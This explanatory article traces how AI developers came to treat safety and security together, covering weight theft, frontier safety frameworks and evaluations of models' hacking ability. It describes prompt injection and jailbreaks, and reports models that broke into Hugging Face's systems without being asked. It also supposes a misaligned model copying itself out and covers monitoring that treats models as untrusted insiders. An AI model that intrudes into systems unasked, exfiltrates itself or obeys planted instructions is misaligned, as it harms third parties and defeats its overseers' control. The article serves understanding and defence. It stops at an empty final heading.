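# How AI developers came to treat safety and security as one concern

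## What safety and security mean at an AI developer

AI safety and AI security are two kinds of work at companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety staff try to keep the harm an AI system may do within tolerable limits. Security staff protect the company's computers, data and models from anyone who has no right to use them. The two groups once had little to do with each other, with researchers studying how models behave and security engineers keeping intruders out of the network. That division became hard to maintain when trained models became worth stealing and able to hack, and when a few broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack.

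The words "safety" and "security" are older than AI and have never been used consistently. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared how engineers in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications used them, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*), and *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that nuclear negotiators therefore had to specify which one they meant. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes two separate terms for Chinese engineers. English already has two terms, but researchers, policymakers and practitioners define them inconsistently, according to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025).

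### Tolerable risk and enforced policy

The standard engineering definition of safety comes from *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for people who draft technical standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on the current values of their society. Something can therefore be safe and still carry some risk. For this reason, the guide discourages the phrase "safety helmet", which a buyer might take for a guarantee, and recommends "protective helmet" instead.

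The definition does not specify the cause of the harm. Designers must consider a product's intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. For an AI developer, safety therefore means keeping the risk of harm from an AI system tolerable, whether the cause is a bug, a badly chosen training goal, a malicious customer, a burglary or anything else.

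Whether an action breaches security depends on what is allowed. Bishop's textbook account, *An Overview of Computer Security* (2004), defines a security policy as "a statement of what is, and what is not, allowed", and a security mechanism as any method, tool or procedure that enforces it. Policies usually cover confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), integrity (preventing improper changes) and availability (keeping a service usable). In Bishop's example, a university forbids students to copy each other's homework, but Anna leaves her files unprotected and Bill copies them. Bill has breached security because the policy forbade the copying, even though nothing prevented it. An accountant who is allowed to edit a firm's books also breaches security by using that access to hide a theft. At an AI developer, security means protecting systems, data and models against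 unauthorised access or use, and the developer decides what it authorises.

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) compares the definitions of safety and security and finds that different parties set the standard for each. Society decides which risks are tolerable, while a system's owner writes its security policy, so Singhal classes AI companies' own safety policies as security. Safety work can stop when risk falls to the level society tolerates, though that level changes. Defending against an attacker who keeps adapting has no stopping point except what the owner decides is good enough.

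### Direction of harm, or intent

Two papers have tried to carry this distinction over to AI, and they draw the line in different places.

Qi and colleagues first distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. Safety typically means preventing a system from harming the world outside it, while security typically means protecting the system itself against malicious outsiders. Khlaaf (2023) had made the same distinction a year earlier in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. Qi and colleagues then add three more contrasts, which describe how the two fields have tended to work and are not strict rules.

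One concerns the threat model, a statement of what must be protected, from whom or what, and with which abilities. Security researchers assume an adversary. Safety researchers have mostly studied accidents, such as a model that meets a situation unlike anything in its training data. (The phrase itself has drifted. Alignment researchers use "threat model" for something closer to what Guide 51 calls a hazardous event, an event that can cause harm, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes.)

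From the threat model follows a difference in the mathematics. Accidents have frequencies, so a safety engineer can estimate how often each kind occurs and reduce the average damage. An attacker looks for the one input that works. Qi and colleagues put it this way: a failure that happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the route to it. In symbols, the safety problem is to choose the system's settings θ so as to achieve

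$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,[L(\theta,x)]$$

and the security problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{a\in A} \; L(\theta,a)$$

where L measures the damage, D is the range of situations that ordinary use produces, and A is everything the attacker is able to do. A good solution to one can be a poor solution to the other. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, improves the worst case and often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The conflict appears outside machine learning too. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* gives the example of emergency maintenance passwords, which engineers add for safety and which hand an intruder another way in.

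The last contrast is institutional. A safety programme of the US National Science Foundation excluded research on defending learning systems against adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded that work under a separate programme. Makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks when the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 telling them to consider cybersecurity as well. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. A word count is weak evidence of what a company does, but this one suggests that people from the safety community wrote the report.

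*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent alone. It defines AI safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes it, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has corrupted the text. The checksum is useless against Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new one to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Alice wants the message to arrive intact in both cases, but she needs a different tool when someone may alter it deliberately.

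The two accounts agree on most examples, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge building on the earlier paper. They disagree about a customer who asks a model for help with a cyberattack and gets it. Qi and colleagues treat this as first of all a safety problem, because the harm falls on others and nobody has tampered with the model. They see a security problem once the customer starts trying to defeat the model's refusals. Lin and colleagues count deliberate misuse as a security threat from the start, although their formal definition fits this case badly, since the customer has not attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations. Neither paper clearly covers an employee who publishes a secret model by mistake, because there is no adversary and the first loss falls on the company itself. Bishop's definition easily covers this case because the disclosure violated policy.

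Later papers differ in how they define the terms. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adopts the definitions of Lin and colleagues. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) uses safety as the umbrella term for preventing unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial". This broader sense is closer to Guide 51. It is also more practical for an AI developer, because nobody there should have to establish what an attacker or a model intended before deciding that the harm counts.

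Intent still matters for choosing a remedy, and developers have names for the main possibilities. Misuse is a person using a model to cause harm. Misalignment is a model pursuing aims, or using means, that its developer did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment more narrowly. The model must know, in a very broad sense of the word, that it is causing harm against the developer's intent. Otherwise the paper calls the result a mistake, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The paper adds structural risks, which arise among many people and systems with no single one at fault. It also warns that the groups overlap. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company.

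### The jobs that used to be separate

All these people look after a very large file that holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Four kinds of staff have traditionally dealt with the risks.

Alignment researchers shape a model's behaviour during training, for instance by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer, and they study why training sometimes produces behaviour that nobody wanted. Khlaaf objects to treating this as the whole of safety, because a system can do exactly what its maker intends and still hurt someone. In her example, a self-driving car can meet its maker's requirement to move into the correct lane before a turn and still break the safety requirement that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, accelerate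 or swerve at more than two metres per second squared.

Testers of dangerous capabilities measure what a malicious user could do with a model. They use evaluations, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In the usual procedure, as Shah and colleagues describe it, testers first work out how someone could cause severe harm with a model's help. They then choose tasks as proxies for the abilities this would require and set a score at which misuse becomes plausible. A model that stays below that score needs no special protection against that danger. Testers may run the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. Isolation matters most when the model is an agent, which can take actions such as running programs or browsing the web.

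A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards, which are measures that limit what it will do or who may use it. Some come from training, such as refusals. Others are applied outside the model: filters that score requests and answers for signs of harm, checks on who holds an account, and rules that reserve risky abilities for vetted customers. Misuse enforcement is the daily work of running these safeguards, which includes finding customers who try to get around them and cutting off their access.

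Information security staff protect the network, the source code, customer data and the model weights. Any company does much of this work, but some of it is specific to AI. For example, Shah and colleagues want few people to be able to access the weights on their own authority, which requires building interfaces that let researchers train and study a model without holding a copy.

At the end of 2023, OpenAI divided its safety work among three teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). One team covered the products then on sale, Preparedness covered the risks of the most advanced models, and Superalignment covered future systems more capable than people. None of the three was an information security team. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI put safety and research under one vice-president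 in July 2026. The company disputes a press report that it disbanded Preparedness that same month, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Four cases

Definitions like these are easiest to judge by applying them to particular events. The last column of the table shows which staff would have handled each case under the old division of work.

| Case | Did a person mean harm? | What needed protection? | Former owner |
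|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the weights | Yes, at least to the company | The secrecy of the weights | Information security |
| A user talks a model out of its refusals | Often, though some users are only curious | People whom the answer could hurt, and the refusals themselves | Misuse enforcement, with alignment researchers |
| Text hidden in a web page misdirects an agent | Yes: the author of the text, while the user is innocent | The user's data, and the agent's loyalty to the user's instructions | Unclear: information security or alignment research |
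| An agent given an honest task breaks into another company's system | No | The other company's system | Alignment research for the behaviour, information security for the sandbox |

The theft of the weights is a breach of security under every definition above, because the weights are an asset and the thief is an adversary. But the worst consequences may fall on people who have never dealt with the developer. Filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's own servers, so the thief gets the model without them and can use it for anything. Qi and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a security failure leads to the kind of harm that safety work exists to prevent, so security is often a precondition of safety.

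Specialists call the second case a jailbreak, and they disagree about whether it matters. In the standard demonstration, a researcher tricks a model into explaining how to build a bomb, and critics object that the instructions are too naive to be of practical use. If safety is the only concern, they have a point. Qi and colleagues reply from the security side that the system is supposed to refuse, so breaking the refusal is a failure even when the answer is useless, and that researchers who study this failure now will be better prepared when the answers become useful. The reply is persuasive as long as models keep improving, as they have so far. It also explains how a developer can truthfully report that refusal training works even though outsiders can defeat it, since the training reduces harm among ordinary users but was never a defence against determined ones. Under Guide 51, the developer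 can hardly disown the problem, because few forms of misuse are easier to foresee.

In the third case, prompt injection, an agent reads a page on its user's behalf and follows instructions that a stranger has put there. The user need not be malicious, and no one has to break into the developer's systems. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which planted text caused Amazon's Q, a business assistant, to produce a link that would send the user's chat history to an attacker if clicked. A security engineer would see a familiar flaw, a program that treats untrusted data as commands, while an alignment researcher would see a model that follows instructions too readily. Lin and colleagues accept both descriptions and say that weak alignment makes a model easier to manipulate in this way. When safety and security were handled separately, each team could reasonably have expected the other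 to fix the problem.

The definitions disagree about the fourth case. It is a safety failure by the test of Lin and colleagues because nobody meant harm, and by the test of Qi and colleagues because the harm ran outward from the AI system. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) expressly excludes it from security by defining the field as defence against malicious actors "other than the model itself". But the affected company's staff see an intruder in their network without permission, and they need to respond as they would to any other intruder. Bishop's account supports them. He holds that in attacks that make a service unavailable, cause and result are important and intention is not, and his example of a dishonest accountant shows that a party with legitimate access to some things can still breach a policy. A definition of security that requires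 a malicious human fails here because it leaves out the intrusion. Requiring only an unauthorised act would make the event a security failure as well as a safety failure.

### Where to look for convergence

Convergence is the growing overlap of safety and security, and there are four places to observe it: threats, controls, organisation and commitments.

Threats overlap when both fields try to prevent the same event, as they now do with prompt injection. Controls overlap when one measure serves both purposes. Shah and colleagues, for example, plan for the possibility that alignment training fails by borrowing methods from computer security. They treat the model as an untrusted insider, restrict what it can reach and monitor what it does. Similarly, a rule that forbids an agent to delete files can stop a clumsy agent or one that an attacker has hijacked. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and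 Safety* (2026) says that whether this is a safety rule or a security rule depends on the source of risk one has in mind, not on its wording.

Organisation covers who holds which job, who reports to whom, and whom the staff call when something goes wrong. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a single board committee for safety and security oversees decisions to release a model. Commitments cover companies' public promises and legal obligations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, is an example because it ties a model's test results to both limits on use and protection against theft.

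A change in one of these four places is poor evidence of a change in another. A board can put "safety" and "security" in a committee's name without changing any controls, and two teams can share a monitoring system for years while reporting to different executives. Shared controls are the hardest of the four to fake and usually the hardest for an outsider to see.

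## Protecting model weights as a condition of safety

The case for treating the theft of weights as a safety problem rests on three premises:

1. Most safeguards act only on the copies of a model that its developer runs.
2. A thief with the weights and enough computing power can run another copy without those safeguards.
3. Some models can cause severe harm if nothing restrains how people use them.

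If all three hold for a model, its developer cannot keep the risk tolerable unless it keeps the weights secret. This applies only to models above some level of capability. A company may want to guard a weaker model too, but for commercial reasons.

A stolen copy of a model's weights retains its trained refusals, unlike filters and account checks, but whoever holds the copy can train the model further until it stops refusing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as the reason for securing weights, warning that a leak or an unauthorised change may allow someone to remove any safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model". Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which OpenAI lists among its options, survives theft better because a model that never learned a technique cannot readily explain it. The thief would first have to find the missing material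 and train the model on it.

Theft is also permanent, because nobody can withdraw stolen weights. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's policy, argues that biological and cyber misuse is a relatively small worry while a model is available only through its developer's interface, because the developer can withdraw the model once the misuse becomes clear.

### RAND's five levels

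The premises do not specify how well a developer must guard the weights, or against whom. The usual reference is the five-level security scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published in 2024 at RAND, an American research institute. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a developer's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
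| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for any easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The same intelligence service can appear in either of the last two rows, depending on how much it is willing to spend to get these particular weights.

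The report also lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates how feasible each is for each class of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The 38 fall into nine categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, begins with running unauthorised code, for example through an unpatched software flaw, and with taking over an employee's login. An attacker needs only one route that works, so a developer that has closed 37 of them may still be easy to steal from. SecurityWeek's June 2024 coverage of the study reported that current methods would probably not be enough to secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

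In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each of its capability thresholds. It has since added an intermediate level, 2+, meant to address insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and exercises that simulate a well-resourced intruder. The company follows RAND's goals for each level but does not commit to the specific measures, which RAND called "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Two companies could therefore both claim SL3 with different defences. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes level 2+ but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

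RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends this approach from model weights to the methods and design knowledge that make models better. It lists 44 attack routes and sets out five security levels of its own. Such knowledge is harder to protect than a file because an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation, which is one reason companies limit what their staff may know. The report's lower levels resemble measures that most leading developers may already have.

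### What the developers require of themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have policies similar to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and such policies are generally called frontier safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's is at version 3.1, from April 2026. Anthropic's is at version 3.4, from July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI's latest published version dates from April 2025, and a separate document covers the company's legal duties.

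OpenAI uses its own list of security controls instead of RAND's levels. It requires them when a model reaches the threshold called High in biology and chemistry, in hacking or in AI self-improvement. Staff get only the access their jobs require, several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure, on-call staff monitor the logs day and night, and outside auditors check the controls. For self-improvement, these controls are the only requirement at High.

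Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+ for models that could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and the same level for hacking, but for different reasons. For weapons, it argues that the people who would gain most from help have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. For hacking, it argues that states might want a capable model, but automated defences may limit the damage, and stricter security would slow research. The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks, because a capable group could steal the weights and publish them for people with few resources to use.

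Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep its present protections or improve on them, both for models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons and for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones. For the first kind of model, it recommends that every developer take precautions against opportunistic theft, such as centrally controlling which outside software employees install. For the second, it recommends security of roughly SL4.

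All three companies have a threshold for the full automation of AI research, and they attach different duties to it.

| Company | Threshold | Security requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause | Its own plan: ambitious research into stronger security. For the industry: roughly SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |
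| Google DeepMind | A model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4, which it says the whole field must adopt |
| OpenAI | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Stop further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

On paper, OpenAI has the strictest rule, since it requires the company to halt work whatever competitors do. But OpenAI also decides which protections are adequate, and in April 2025 it had not yet done so. It expected to update the framework before any model reached the top threshold, called Critical, but its Astra model reached Critical in hacking first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that Astra might have reached the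 threshold and that the company was still rewriting the framework. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The published framework had no fixed standard by which outsiders could judge whether those protections were enough.

### ASL-3 and the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. ASL-3 included a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft. The deployment standard mainly addressed people with modest resources who might use a model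 to make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) later judged that the standard was feasible at a reasonable cost, and credited the policy with pushing the company to build better filters for requests and answers. The thresholds worked less well because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed one. The company therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution, which protected users but gave it a weak case when it tried to persuade governments and competitors to act.

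In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The threats covered by the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's refusals across the board, was more likely than theft to cause this. It also said few employees would be capable of the theft. This ranking is reasonable, but it overlooks that a developer can patch a jailbreak, while an insider who publishes the weights permanently gives everyone an unguarded model.

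Version 3.0, in February 2026, made a larger change by moving Anthropic's most demanding security goals into its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argued that one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections it had set out for more capable models. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic chose not to define the higher ASLs so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would defeat their purpose. It set itself public targets that it grades but does not treat as binding, including research projects on "unprecedented levels" of security.

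Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in the same revision. One executive justified the change by telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic replaced the promise with two narrower ones, both for models that cross the threshold for automated research. It will delay such a model if the company clearly leads the field and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay such a model if all its competitors have strong protections and its own are worse. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases.

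Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model on 30 November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers will use the time to develop new protections, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. News reports disagree about what stopped. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training of at least six weeks, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases. Either way, Anthropic stopped without a binding pledge, and it can start again without passing a test that outsiders know in advance.

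### How much a theft would change

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, pose a serious problem for the case for keeping weights secret. The best of them trail the strongest closed models by some months. If a free model will soon match a closed one, stealing the closed model's weights only gives the thief the same capabilities sooner.

How much time a thief gains depends on when the theft happens. Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one six months after the closed one's release. A thief who copies the closed model on release day gains six months. One who copies it two months earlier, while the developer is still testing it, gains eight, and one who copies it seven months after release gains nothing. If the gap is three months instead of six, the same thieves gain three months, five months and nothing. Security therefore matters most before release and soon after it.

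The value of those months depends on the danger. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window" for hacking, a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Six months of repairs could prevent a lot of damage if the owners of vulnerable systems make them. The same delay may achieve less against a biological weapon, because defences can take longer to build. It would still help if open-weight developers left the dangerous knowledge out of their own models.

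A few months could be decisive in automated AI research. Under Anthropic's definition of doubled progress, six months would bring as much improvement as a year at the ordinary pace. OpenAI's example of its Critical threshold is a new generation every four weeks, or six generations in six months. A thief would need enormous computing power to keep up, but a state might have it. This helps explain why Google DeepMind recommends security level 2+ for hacking and level 4 for automated research.

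Some frameworks allow for the difficulty. Google DeepMind may accept lower security if comparable public models have weaker protection, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that this has happened and that relaxing them would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI's conditions are better because, under Google DeepMind's rule, two companies could each cite the other's weak security as a reason not to improve their own.

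A competitor can also imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, someone sends a model a large number of requests and trains a second model on the answers. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a September 2026 post about disrupting a coordinated campaign of this kind. In 2024, Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect its less capable models against distillation because they had not reached dangerous thresholds, but it said distillation remained a concern for more capable models. Distillation copies only what appears in a model's answers, so if the filters work, the imitator never receives the most dangerous ones, though it may still copy general skill at programming or reasoning. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, so developers must rely on misuse enforcement to stop it.

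Finally, the promised security may not stop a determined state. Level 2+ is not designed to, and ASL-3 does not cover insiders whom a state has compromised. Even the recommendations for the most dangerous models may fall short. Anthropic wants automated researchers to be safe from teams backed by "top-tier states" and suggests that this would take roughly SL4. But a model that could do the work of a whole AI company would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which calls for SL5 on RAND's scale. Anthropic says the level should depend on which capable attackers remain outside a credible safety regime for the whole industry. SL4 might be enough if the leading states joined such a regime, but none exists yet.

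Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind reply that one company cannot solve this alone. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose three companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of losing its weights within a year. The chance that at least one set of weights gets out is

$$1-(1-0.2)^3 \approx 49\%$$

If one company halves its own risk, the total risk falls only to about 42 per cent, compared with 27 per cent if all three do. The real benefit of acting alone may be even smaller, since a thief who fails at one company can try the next. A company whose model is far ahead of the others should still reduce its own risk, because a thief cannot get an equivalent anywhere else.

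## Models that can hack, and safeguards against their misuse

A model that is good at hacking could help someone steal another model's weights, so the people who guard weights have reason to follow what models can do. Hacking is also the dangerous capability where safety and security work overlap most. Safety staff measure how well models can hack because the skill is dangerous, and security staff have to defend against attacks that use it. Security staff also want to use the skill themselves, because they must find flaws in software before they can repair them, whereas they have no use for a model that can design a pathogen.

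OpenAI already uses models to sort almost all of its security alerts before a person sees them, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Brockman, OpenAI's president, also had an agent inspect his personal website. In about fifteen minutes it found thirteen problems, including email settings that let strangers forge messages from him. An attacker could have used an agent to find the same problems. Brockman's agent then spent about an hour fixing them.

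### Three simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, measures models' hacking ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge usually tests a single skill. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out many steps in sequence, as a real intruder would.

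In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and that it averaged 22 across all its attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

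Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to restrict access and to start an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's results partly support them, since GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did. But the similarity is at least as good a reason to worry about both models as to dismiss the concern.

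| Range | Model | AISI reported in 2026 | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
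| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

By May, AISI's shorter tests were also becoming too easy for the models. The institute estimates how long a task can be, in hours of expert work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The longest task takes an expert only 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take eight hours or more. AISI could still produce an estimate only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

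AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, helped review the design. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network's three separate systems of accounts and computers, for the corporate, management and research departments. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and the machines run protective software. Unlike in the earlier ranges, AISI planted no weak path for the models to find.

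Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection but no login for the company's systems. AISI told it only its objective, which was to recover the stored form of the password for the research department's main administrator account. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

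Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a well-run company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so it warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not describe the models as released to the public. The results do give some idea of what a thief could do with the weights, since a thief would not run the safeguards either.

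No person or AI system responded to the intrusion, although automatic protection was running. This omission may matter a lot, since a real security team would have had most of a day to notice the median attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85. It scored only 52 per cent on evading detection, up from 51.

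AISI had intended the models to break into machines at the edge of the network first, but an error in the router's configuration let them reach protected services without doing so, by forging connections that appeared to come from inside. Real companies make such errors too, so the mistake weakens conclusions about very carefully run networks more than conclusions about ordinary ones. But Zero Energy also differs from ordinary networks in that it is small, has no real users or old equipment, and does not use the cloud services that most organisations rely on for logins.

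### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

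OpenAI made the decision about GPT-6 Astra three months before AISI published its results. The model scored perfectly on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days that were not part of the test. In trials led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary account administrator privileges on a hardened operating system.

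Irregular was more reserved, finding that attackers using GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that the model did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The disagreement depends partly on how well defended a target must be to count as hardened, which OpenAI's two conditions do not specify. Given that uncertainty and a successful browser attack, treating the model as Critical was the sensible choice.

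OpenAI acted on the rating before it was final. On 7 August 2026, eleven days before the announcement that Axios covered, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also extended chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, to every use of Astra as an agent. This monitoring came from alignment research, but its alarms now alert security staff and trigger a response that can interrupt the model.

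OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August. OpenAI said it required safeguards both because outsiders might misuse Astra and because Astra might attack something without anyone asking it to.

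Brockman acknowledged in August that the Hugging Face incident had shown "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one level below Critical, and which later failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A more capable unreleased model also took part, so GPT-5.6 Sol's contribution is unclear. Still, a model's failure on the hardest range is weak reassurance, because the models reached Hugging Face partly by using passwords and keys that had already leaked online, which testers tend to leave out of carefully designed networks.

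### Attacks by people

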